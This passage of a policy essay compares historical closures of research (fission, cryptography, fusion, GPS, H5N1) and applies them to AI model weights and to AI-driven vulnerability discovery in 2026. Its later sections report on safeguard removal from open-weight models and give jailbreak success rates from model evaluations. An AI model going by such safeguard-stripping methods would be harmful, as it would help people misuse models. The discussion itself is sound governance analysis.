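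In 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, stopped funding university research done with any organisation on any of thirteen government lists. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026) called the change a long-sought reform. In August the department ordered 30 universities to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran or risk losing federal money, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026).

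The new rules may conflict with NSDD-189. The Department of War's (2026) guide to reviewing proposals still uses the directive's definition of fundamental research, but the directive also bars restrictions on the "conduct" and publication of unclassified research unless a statute provides for them. The guide cites a statute for the ban on collaborating with organisations on one of the lists, but cites departmental memoranda for the wider ban. The department could reply that refusing to fund a collaboration does not restrict the research itself.

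The NSF plans a similar ban for the 2027 fiscal year. In her testimony, *Protecting American Innovation*, Keiser (2026), the foundation's head of research security, adds that it has begun to check some proposals for "foreseeable national security considerations". It started with quantum information science in 2025 and extended the checks to many of its technology programmes in 2026. The checks are rather like the NSA's reading of cryptography proposals in 1980, except that the foundation now runs them itself. In December, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that the foundation had dropped some of its most disputed plans for grants but was still under pressure to revise its security policies.

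Corson's panel shared part of the reasoning behind the 2026 bans, since it also worried more about know-how than about papers. But the panel would have restricted who could take part only in the few projects that met all four of its conditions, whereas the bans apply to fundamental research in any field, however remote from weapons.

### Why governments opened magnetic fusion research

Research on magnetic fusion began in secret and was later opened. The aim is to produce power by heating hydrogen until its nuclei join. No solid wall could hold gas that hot, so physicists try to confine it with magnetic fields. The United States began a secret programme, later called Project Sherwood, in 1951, and Britain and the Soviet Union also had secret programmes.

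The military reason for secrecy was that a working fusion reactor might have been a cheap source of bomb material, because fusion releases neutrons, which can turn uranium into plutonium. The Atomic Energy Act also made the work secret by default. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1953 to 1958, favoured secrecy and wanted the United States to be the first to succeed. Many of the physicists wanted to publish, partly because the problem was proving much harder than they had hoped and secrecy kept out people who might help.

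In April 1956 Kurchatov visited Britain with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and gave a lecture at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He openly described Soviet fusion experiments, including some that had produced neutrons. Soviet physicists had first hoped the neutrons came from thermonuclear fusion, but further tests showed they did not. His audience learned that Soviet researchers were working along similar lines to their own and had the same difficulty keeping the hot gas in place with magnets.

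After that, secrecy protected very little from the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States began to share their own results, and the British pressed to publish theirs. In January 1958 the British announced that a machine at Harwell called ZETA had probably achieved fusion, but they had to withdraw the claim within months. By then, none of the three countries had a fusion reactor or was close to building one. The United States and Britain declassified fusion research in time for a United Nations conference in Geneva that September, where the Americans exhibited working equipment and the Soviets brought volumes of papers.

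Kurchatov's lecture was probably not enough by itself to open fusion research, since the Atomic Energy Commission took more than two years to finish doing so. It also helped that a fusion reactor now looked decades away, which made the worry about plutonium remote, and that governments wanted the prestige of showing their work in Geneva.

The United States later gained from the exchange. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported much better results from a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Western colleagues were sceptical, so a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow the next year and confirmed the reported temperatures. Princeton soon converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak.

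However, the American government kept much of the research on another approach to fusion secret until 1993. This approach uses lasers to crush a tiny pellet of fuel, which involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb.

### How civilian users got around degraded GPS

The US Air Force built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for the armed forces, but the satellites also broadcast a free signal for civilians. A receiver finds its position by timing signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes the measured distance wrong by about 30 metres.

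The designers expected the civilian GPS signal to be much less precise than the encrypted military one, but in tests it was accurate to within 20 or 30 metres. Because the Pentagon feared an enemy would use the signal to guide weapons, in 1990 it turned on Selective Availability, which made the satellites broadcast slightly wrong times to civilian users. Military receivers could remove the error, but civilian receivers could be off by 100 metres, and occasionally more.

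Within months of introducing the policy, the Pentagon had to switch the errors off for its own troops, because the armed forces did not have enough military receivers for the Gulf War and had bought thousands of civilian ones. It restored the errors in 1991.

By then civilians had a way around the errors, known as differential GPS. A receiver at a precisely surveyed point, such as a lighthouse, compares its measured distance to each satellite with the true distance and broadcasts the difference as a correction. A nearby ship receives signals with almost the same errors, so it can use the correction to remove them. The method removed most of the deliberate error and some natural errors, so a corrected receiver could be more accurate than an uncorrected one would have been without Selective Availability.

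The Coast Guard built a network of these stations for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration began work on a system for aircraft. Companies sold corrections to surveyors and farmers. One part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part introduced, and a capable enemy could have set up reference stations as well. The errors mostly affected people who could not afford corrections or were out of range. In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council recommended switching Selective Availability off.

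The Pentagon wanted time to find another way to deny the GPS signal to an enemy. In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the deliberate errors in the civilian signal within ten years, with a yearly review from 2000. He ended them at the first opportunity, in May 2000. By then GPS had more than four million users. The armed forces had shown that they could block the civilian signal in one region without degrading it elsewhere, which gave the Pentagon less reason to object.

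Foreign competition probably played some part. Russia's navigation satellites sent signals without deliberate errors, although too few were working to provide a reliable service. European governments were planning their own system, partly because they did not want to depend on the American military, and they still built it after the United States stopped adding errors to its signal. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to use Selective Availability.

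GPS was a service rather than a research finding, and the government gave up only part of its advantage when it stopped adding errors to the civilian signal. It kept the encrypted military signal and could add the errors again for as long as the older satellites lasted.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both. Officials worried that someone could use the details to cause a pandemic, so they asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice.

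That December, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed this on as a request, not an order. Both journals were willing to consider it but wanted the government to arrange access to the missing details for scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary sixty-day pause in this kind of work, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

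Influenza researchers were the main opponents. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, a group of mostly flu specialists concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full after a delay. They argued that the findings would help countries watch for dangerous changes in the virus. Some of those countries had supplied virus samples and expected to see what researchers learned from them.

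Nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively. Published fundamental research is exempt from American export controls, but withheld details could lose that exemption, so officials might have had to get licences to send them to the foreign health agencies that most needed them. Officials also had no agreed procedure for choosing recipients.

At the end of March the board considered revised manuscripts and new information from the government. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Members said the revised papers made the risks and benefits clearer, but the lack of a system for sharing the details also influenced the vote. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting's agenda had favoured publication.

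The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. Both papers came out by the end of June.

The government then focused on which experiments to fund. This avoided the conflict with NSDD-189, which protects the results of fundamental research but does not require anyone to fund it. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies (research that gives a virus new or stronger abilities) on influenza and two other diseases. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system required officials to review the riskiest proposals before funding them.

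On 5 May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The order also paused such funding in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, which they had 120 days to do but took almost fifteen months. The NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the new policy on 28 July 2026. The policy bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires stricter review and reporting for the life sciences in general.

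Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on what the research might lead to. It also restricts a second category, international research of concern. Judging research by its possible consequences can catch dangers that a list would miss, but it requires officials to predict results, which the NSA failed to do when it approved the grant that funded RSA.

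A funding ban does not stop research that others pay for, and the 2025 order also told officials to find ways to limit that research. The NIH may limit some of it through the institutions it funds. AIP reports that a draft biosafety policy from August 2026 would require any institution that takes NIH money to follow the policy's rules in all experiments with biohazards, including those the NIH does not fund.

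## What explains when states close research and when closing works?

Whether a state tries to close research is a separate question from whether the closure holds, and a state may well try hard where it has little chance of success. The NSA spent years trying to restrain academic cryptography and mostly failed. In the spring of 1940, the US government did almost nothing to close fission research, but the physicists kept their results out of the journals.

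The table below compares the main cases. An independent producer is anyone who can reach the result, or supply the product, without help from the others. A physical bottleneck is something scarce or expensive that a rival needs besides the information.

| | Fission papers, 1940 | Cryptography, 1975–2000 | Satellite images, from 1999 | Magnetic fusion, 1951–58 | GPS errors, 1990–2000 | H5N1 details, 2011–12 |
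|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Two months to nearly three years for the plutonium idea | Two to six years for Britain's secret work | A few years at a given sharpness | Almost none | Years for a rival system, none for corrections | Probably short |
| Foreign availability | Low once war began | Rising, and high by the late 1990s | Low in 2001, high by 2020 | High | Partial | High, as one group was Dutch |
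| Independent producers | Groups in at least five countries | A few dozen academics, later many firms | One company in 2001, firms in eight foreign countries by 2020 | Three governments | Two governments, many sources of corrections | Two groups |
| Legal authority | None over journals | Weak over papers, strong over exports | Strong over American companies | Strong | Complete | Weak in the US, stronger in the Netherlands |
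| Dependence on public money | Low | High for research, low for software | Government was a major customer | Total | Total for the satellites | Partial |
| Physical bottleneck | Huge | None | Satellites and rockets | Large machines | Satellites, but not for corrections | Laboratories and virus samples |
| Cost to the state's own users | Low | High by the 1990s | Lost sales, less public information in wartime | Slower research | High | High |
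| Did closure hold? | In the journals, but not against spies | Not for papers; about five years for exports | Until foreign firms caught up | Until governments ended it in 1958 | No | No |

### What makes a closure hold

Legal authority alone explains little about whether closing works. The US government had complete control of the GPS signal, but civilians still found a way around the errors it deliberately added. It had no power over the *Physical Review* in 1940, but the editor cooperated anyway. Authority helps when it covers every possible supplier, as it did when the only company selling sharp satellite images was American. Public funding has the same limit. The government paid for all American research on magnetic fusion, but that gave it no control over Soviet physicists.

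The number of producers matters more, and the number willing to publish matters most. In the spring of 1939, any one of three groups could have ended the secrecy by publishing, and the French group did. By the summer of 1940 there were at least as many capable groups, but the war had given most of them their own reasons not to publish.

Physical bottlenecks probably protected the bomb better than withholding papers did. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion by August 1945. The Manhattan Project spent about 60 per cent of its budget on separating the useful form of uranium from the rest, and only about 8 per cent on scientific work. A rival who had read every American paper would still have needed the factories. The Soviet project was also short of uranium, and the stocks it captured in Germany brought its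 first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

Vermeer (2024) concludes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, that governments can control physical things far more easily than information. A programmer who read the RSA paper, for example, needed only a computer to implement its encryption method. Vermeer thinks the export rules very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users could still get it, and they may have been the people the security agencies worried about most.

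### A simple model of when closing pays

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Closing pays when

p × B × d > C

Here p is the chance that the closure holds, B is the value to the state of each month its rivals go without the result, d is the delay in months, and C is the cost of closing. B and C must be in the same units, such as millions of dollars.

Suppose p is 0.5, B is 10 and C is 40. If closing would delay rivals by 12 months, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 10 × 12 = 60, which is more than C, so closing is worthwhile. If it would delay them by only 3 months, the expected benefit is 15 and closing is not worthwhile. The break-even point is a delay of 8 months.

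Most factors in the table affect one of these terms. A short lead time or a foreign supplier reduces d, many producers or weak laws reduce p, and harm to the state's own users raises C. Physical bottlenecks are harder to classify because d counts only the extra delay that closing causes. If a rival needs four years to build its factories and will find the missing result during that time anyway, withholding the paper adds no delay.

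The Pentagon's purchase of satellite pictures of Afghanistan in 2001 fits the model well. The delay lasted only a couple of months, but p was close to one and the price was small by the standards of a war. In *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing*, Vedda (2017) thought that such a purchase was no longer possible because the number of satellites had grown. Magnetic fusion also fits, since d was close to zero once Kurchatov had spoken. The Americans still took another two years to finish opening the field.

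The value of d can differ greatly between rivals, as it did for Turner's plutonium paper. Ord dates the idea to May 1940 in the United States, July 1940 in Germany and early 1941 in Britain. The Soviet Union learned of it only in March 1943, from spies. Withholding the paper therefore delayed Germany, the country Szilard feared, by at most about two months. But it did very little harm, because the physicists who needed the result could still read it. At the invented values above, a two-month delay has a benefit of 10, so closing is worthwhile if its harm is less than 10.

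The model fits badly in at least three ways.

Rivals may not benefit from a result as soon as it is published, because they may not notice it. The Berkeley letter on neptunium had been in print for almost three years before Soviet physicists made use of it, and they did so only because spies had drawn their attention to plutonium. Ord also reports that Soviet physicists published graphite's properties as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without the Germans noticing. If so, part of what Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold was available in the same journal. This weakens the case that the secrecy mattered, but it also means that publishing would not necessarily have helped Germany.

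The model also treats d as fixed, but closing can shorten it. In 1999 a new American law put nearly all satellite exports under the rules for munitions. Vedda writes that strict controls prompted many countries to invest in technology that would free them from American suppliers. By March 2017 at least twelve other countries had launched satellites with a resolution of one metre or better. The controls explain only part of this, because some of those countries would have launched such satellites anyway, for prestige or for their own armed forces.

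Finally, many of the costs arrive month by month. Suppose closing costs 4 a month instead of 40 at the start. A 12-month delay then brings 60 and costs 48, while a 3-month delay brings 15 and costs 12. Closing is worthwhile however long the delay, as long as p × B, here 5, exceeds the monthly cost. But if rivals catch up after 12 months and the state keeps the restriction for 20, the cost rises to 80 and the benefit stays at 60. The limit on images of Israel lasted too long in roughly this way. Export-strength encryption kept causing harm after the rules ended. Vermeer notes that in 2023 researchers linked the practice of allowing weak encryption to flaws in a radio standard that public safety organisations use worldwide.

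Secrecy can also do more harm as more people need the information. In 1940 a few dozen physicists could exchange manuscripts privately. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, warned President Truman in a letter that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) reproduces the letter. Bush wanted to exchange scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union but did not propose sharing how to build the bomb.

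### Why states close research when it may not pay

Officials have to act before anyone can measure B. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated the amount at "something like a pound or two". Research that looked militarily worthless under Perrin's estimate now looked like perhaps the most valuable in the world. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Szilard was right to take the danger seriously, but he acted on a fear. The NSA did too, and Inman later decided that he had worried too much.

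Secrecy can worsen a state's estimates of how long its monopoly will last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used his control of information to win arguments about how long the American monopoly would last. Bush, Szilard and the chemist James Conant thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb fairly soon, but the secrecy rules prevented them from making their case. In early 1946 Truman believed the monopoly would last a long time. Even military planners lacked basic facts. A January 1946 plan called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

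*Controlling Tomorrow* turns a similar argument into a formal model. States use secrecy to stop a technology spreading, but secrecy also hides how far ahead they are. The paper concludes that states therefore usually discover how close their rivals are only when the technology is emerging or in use. In the terms used above, officials who rely on secrecy are likely to overestimate d.

Agencies also weigh harms differently. The NSA would have lost intelligence if foreigners adopted strong codes, but it did not bear the loss when a software company missed a sale or a thief read a customer's messages. Suppose closing research brings the agency a benefit of 15 and does 40 in harm, of which only 10 falls on the agency. The country loses 25 overall, while the agency gains 5. This can happen without anyone in the agency being dishonest, since their job is to protect its mission. An agency can also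 favor openness when closing would be better for the country. The NSF existed to fund published science, and it would not have suffered the main harm if a paper had helped a foreign government hide its messages.

That may be why the outcome so often depended on who else was involved. Universities, software firms and other departments all had reasons to resist the restrictions on cryptography, and several had lawyers. In 1940, by contrast, hardly anyone outside physics knew that research was being restricted.

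War made people more willing to accept secrecy, as it did with the physicists in 1940. Fear of a rival can have the same effect in peacetime, even among people who expect secrecy to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe cite surveys from September 1945 in which about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the atomic bomb, though 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

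Restrictions adopted in an emergency can also outlast it. Wellerstein told Grace that the people who set up atomic secrecy thought it would be temporary, and that even the military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war.

### How much the cases can prove

The table has seven possible explanations and only six cases, so almost any pattern in it could be a coincidence. Most of the cases are also American, and a government that faced less resistance from courts, universities and newspapers might have tried to close research more often or kept more of it closed.

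The cases are also not independent. The Atomic Energy Act kept fusion research secret by default, and the officials and academics who argued about cryptography in 1980 knew what physicists had done in 1940. If one closure fails because people remember an earlier failure, the two are weaker evidence than two independent failures would be.

Successful secrets are hard to count. The well-known secrecy orders in academic cryptography are the handful that inventors fought in public. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people, notes that the US government has issued hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography-related patents. Most of those inventors presumably did not object publicly. Even specialists see only part of the record. Wellerstein chose not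 to get access to official secrets when he wrote his history of nuclear secrecy, which left gaps in his account but allowed him to publish whatever he found, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Restricted Data*.

Hindsight distorts the cases that did become public. Wellerstein complained to Grace that popular accounts omit Szilard's mistakes and portray him as a pure visionary. In 1934 Szilard did not know which nuclear reaction he was looking for, and he planned to start with iridium, which would not have worked. An official who dismissed him then was being fairly sensible. Many other scientists must have warned of dangers that never materialised, and historians have had little reason to write about them.

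Zaidi and Dafoe suggest a partial remedy. They treat the early nuclear years as close to a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they put less weight on how events ended than on how people formed beliefs and responded to information. That approach suits the cases here. The failure of the 1939 plan is weak evidence of how often such plans fail, but Joliot's letter is good evidence that a scientist may refuse to join if other laboratories can still publish.

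### What scholars conclude about AI, and the objections

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that they disagree about secrecy. One of the more cautious is Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her view that Szilard's efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation. This means secrecy was a reasonable bet given what people knew at the time, but it may have made little difference because the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

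Ord is more pessimistic. He estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. An AI developer with equally good security should therefore expect rivals to be close behind, and cannot plan to build a powerful system first and then use its lead to make the system safe. The main objection, which Ord raises himself, is that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and it had unusual help from foreigners who sympathised with communism. He still guesses that spying will remain very effective.

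But a rival that obtains a leaked idea must still build the weapon. The Soviet Union tested its bomb four years after the Americans, and the usual estimate is that spying saved it only one or two years. Ord's conclusion is stronger if a rival can use a stolen AI technique almost at once than if it must first spend years acquiring computers.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom reasons mostly from theory. He argues that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, more developers will be close to the front, and the leader will find it harder to pause for safety work without losing its lead. Publishing the science and code also makes it harder for one government to take over, he argues, because it spreads the work over more people and countries. But publishing what the systems can do makes it easier for a government to step in, because it shows officials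 when and where to act. Bostrom considers starting open and closing later, which might capture the early benefits of sharing and avoid some of the later risks. However, nobody could then treat the early openness as a promise to share the most advanced systems.

Other writers use earlier laws as models for controlling AI research. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for classifying sensitive AI research, including research done outside government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites that Act and the 1951 patent secrecy law, and proposes that high-risk organisations submit their results to an authority before publishing them. The treaty proposal suggests that governments start with research publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

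These precedents show that a legislature can pass such laws, but they are poor evidence that the laws would work for AI. The Atomic Energy Act came after the worst leaks, and a country that wanted a bomb needed enormous factories as well as information. Prepublication review needs a reviewer who can recognise a dangerous result, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* itself acknowledges that the field has no strong basis for predicting how changes in the way a model is built will affect what it can do. The argument that researchers will respect the law has better support, since physicists complied in 1940 when no law required it. But Hellman read his students' papers aloud after a warning that he might be breaking the law. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists the history of information controls as a subject for study.

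Vermeer thinks the best precedent depends on the kind of AI. An international system like the nuclear one might suit AI that could do great harm and needs expensive equipment that inspectors can monitor. He advises caution about copying the encryption controls for any kind of AI, because they damaged American companies, security and trust in the government.

Critics object that AI differs too much from the bomb for these lessons to apply. Zaidi and Dafoe still think the comparison is useful, but they list many of the differences. Private companies lead AI development, the science is more public and international than nuclear technology was, and AI already has large economic uses. People had seen what happened to Hiroshima when they debated how to control nuclear weapons, but governments may have to decide about AI before it causes any comparable disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that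 extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious ceiling. If they are right, B could keep rising as AI improves, giving governments more reason to close research even when they expect only a short delay.

RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against expecting too much from simple analogies, and would place AI in a longer history of international regulation that began with the telegraph union of 1865. Hatz replies to the critics that differences between two technologies can make comparing them useful. For example, if a policy worked for uranium only because inspectors could find and count the material, that is a reason to doubt the policy would work for software. But she notes that AI changes so fast that the most relevant analogy may shift before researchers finish studying it. Drawing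 on earlier work on computing hardware, she also says that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on the chips used for training.

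## How does withholding model weights differ from withholding a paper or an image?

Someone who downloads a model that finds software flaws can use it without understanding how it finds them, and the file will still run next year. Szilard wanted to withhold the fact that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Knowing this could save a rival from a mistake, but the rival would still have to build the reactor. The NSA tried to withhold methods, which take skill to apply. The Pentagon bought up pictures. A picture of an airfield needs little interpretation, but it loses most of its military value once the aircraft move.

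The nearest precedent is the source code of PGP, which, like model weights, worked on any computer that had a copy. But Zimmermann wrote that program himself, and other programmers could have written an equivalent from published papers. Nobody can write billions of weights by hand, so a rival without the file must pay for a training run.

### Expensive to produce, cheap to copy

Many facts are easy to rediscover, especially for someone who already knows roughly where to look. Szilard paid for his 1939 neutron experiment with a loan from a friend, and Joliot's team got the same result independently. Other facts are much harder to reach. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers knowledge that only a handful of the world's best scientists could produce. A state could presumably keep such knowledge to itself for longer.

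Weights are expensive to produce, even for a rival who knows how. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours for the second version of the Swiss model. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one specialised chip, so a single chip would need more than a thousand years. The main training runs took about 2 million of those hours, and the allocation also had to cover experiments and later stages of training. The larger finished model, however, is a 132-gigabyte file that downloads in about three hours at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for a home connection.

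A rival does not need the same file, though, only a model with similar abilities, and somebody may be willing to pay for one. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. A wealthy state or company could do the same with today's largest models, but students could not.

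According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to produce it themselves. A new scientific insight helps strong laboratories that had just missed it. Code helps weaker engineers, since strong ones could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford the training. Withholding weights should therefore hold back criminals, small firms and poorer states more than it holds back a major power, which is usually the rival officials have in mind.

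### What a release makes permanent

People who download Apertus must first accept an acceptable use policy, and the team can send them updates. The team could close the download page, but the licence lets users pass copies on, and existing copies would keep working. Once weights are public, closing access later will almost certainly fail to keep them out of circulation, regardless of the law.

Further training can remove the safeguards in those copies. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts thousands of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, with their safeguards deliberately removed. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for a harmless purpose.

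Before releasing its models, the Apertus team made versions that no longer refused dangerous requests, tested how useful they were for weapons, cyberattacks and other harms, and gave them to outside evaluators. Even with the safeguards in place, a standard set of harmful requests succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time on the smaller model and 29.1 per cent on the larger. Xu and colleagues say this fits their view that the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability. That is uncomfortable for whoever funds the next version, because every improvement in ability weakens this defence.

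Running a released model still requires hardware, though much less than training it does. An outside company compressed the larger Apertus model to run on one chip with 96 gigabytes of memory by storing many of its numbers less precisely. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to the same degree, would need at least eight such chips. Scarce hardware limits how many copies an attacker can run at once, but one copy may be enough to find a flaw.

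If Switzerland kept the next Apertus secret, everyone would still have version 1.5 and instructions for improving it. The Swiss team made 1.5 by training the first version further. The main runs took about 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 5 for training the first version from scratch. A foreign laboratory could start from 1.5 in the same way, so closing the next version would withhold only the improvement, and only until others made a similar one. The improvement could still be large if the new model used far more computing power or a new method. A satellite company that stops selling pictures has a stronger position, because its old pictures go out of date.

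### Four things a project can publish

An open project can release its weights, training data, code and methods, and a government could close any one of these and leave the others public. Apertus publishes all four, along with a charter of the values its makers want the models to follow. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes another fully open family of models, whose developers released every stage, intermediate copy and piece of training data.

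| Part | What others can do with it | What happens if a state closes only this part |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run and modify the model at once | Others can build a similar model but must pay for the training |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from, or train another model on it | Others can run the model but cannot repeat or fully inspect its training |
| Code | Run the same training process on their own computers | Good engineers can rewrite much of it from the published methods |
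| Methods | Learn which choices worked without paying for the failures | Others can use the model but must work out for themselves how to build a better one |

Closing Apertus's training data would achieve little, because the model is trained only on publicly available material that the original providers would still offer. A government could hide how the team selected and filtered that material, but the current selection is already public.

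Whether a state has more reason to withhold a model's weights or the methods behind it depends on whom the state is worried about. Xu and colleagues note that the developers of the strongest open models usually release only the weights. This gives users a working model but withholds what would help a competitor build the next one. A government that feared criminals would have reason to do the opposite, publishing the methods and withholding the weights. If it feared a rival state's laboratories, it might care more about withholding the methods.

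Even the Apertus team withholds the criteria for its manual tests of dangerous uses, because publishing them could help someone cause harm. Outsiders can ask for the report on those tests.

### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders?

Publication can help people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the balance varies by technology. Publication does little for attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway or who cannot apply it, and it helps defenders a lot if the knowledge leads to an effective, inexpensive fix that spreads easily.

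It is usually better to disclose a software flaw, because a programmer can often write a patch, a small change that removes the flaw, within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Nuclear engineering is at the other extreme. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build a better shelter. Locks are in between. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

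In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that AI often resembles physical locks, whose flaws are hard to fix, more than software, which can be patched. When criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, not the wider benefits of open science.

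Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and to disregard the common argument that withholding a result is pointless because someone else will soon publish it. This makes sense for a community that can agree on a rule, but it is difficult for a government to follow. A state cannot set the rule for foreign laboratories, so it has to ask what they will release.

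### Software flaws found by AI in 2026

Models became much better at finding software flaws while that argument was still mostly theoretical. On one academic test, they found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was especially good at finding them.

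The results show how much the defenders' advantage depends on people who can write patches. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the company's count of 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects, of which 97 had patches. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches. The share with patches had doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without them had tripled to about 4,500. Anthropic had listed nearly 38,000 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had checked only 6,376.

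These figures are disputed and incomplete. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft fix flaws in their own products without appearing in the ledger. The number of fixes is probably well above either count.

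Large and small projects had very different experiences. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then put more than 100 developers on the work, and its April release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. That autumn, the maintainer of radare2, a free tool for analysing programs, received 372 reports in one email. He runs the project alone as a hobby, and its policy promises to fix known flaws within 24 hours. *Myths in R2Land* (2026), which he wrote under the name pancake, reports no false alarms among the 372.

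A patch also protects only the people who install it. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies take weeks or months to do so. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. As a more hopeful sign, it mentions that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, thinks the flood of patches may have peaked.

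So far there is little evidence that attackers have exploited this backlog. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. But some attacks go unnoticed, and defenders had the model first, so these figures are weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights in April.

Secrecy about any one flaw is also becoming less useful. Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker privately and publish the details after a fixed period. Starting in 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for others, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Google's security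 researchers will also move to 30 days, but not until January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). The risk of rediscovery is shortening deadlines even though maintainers with hundreds of reports need more time.

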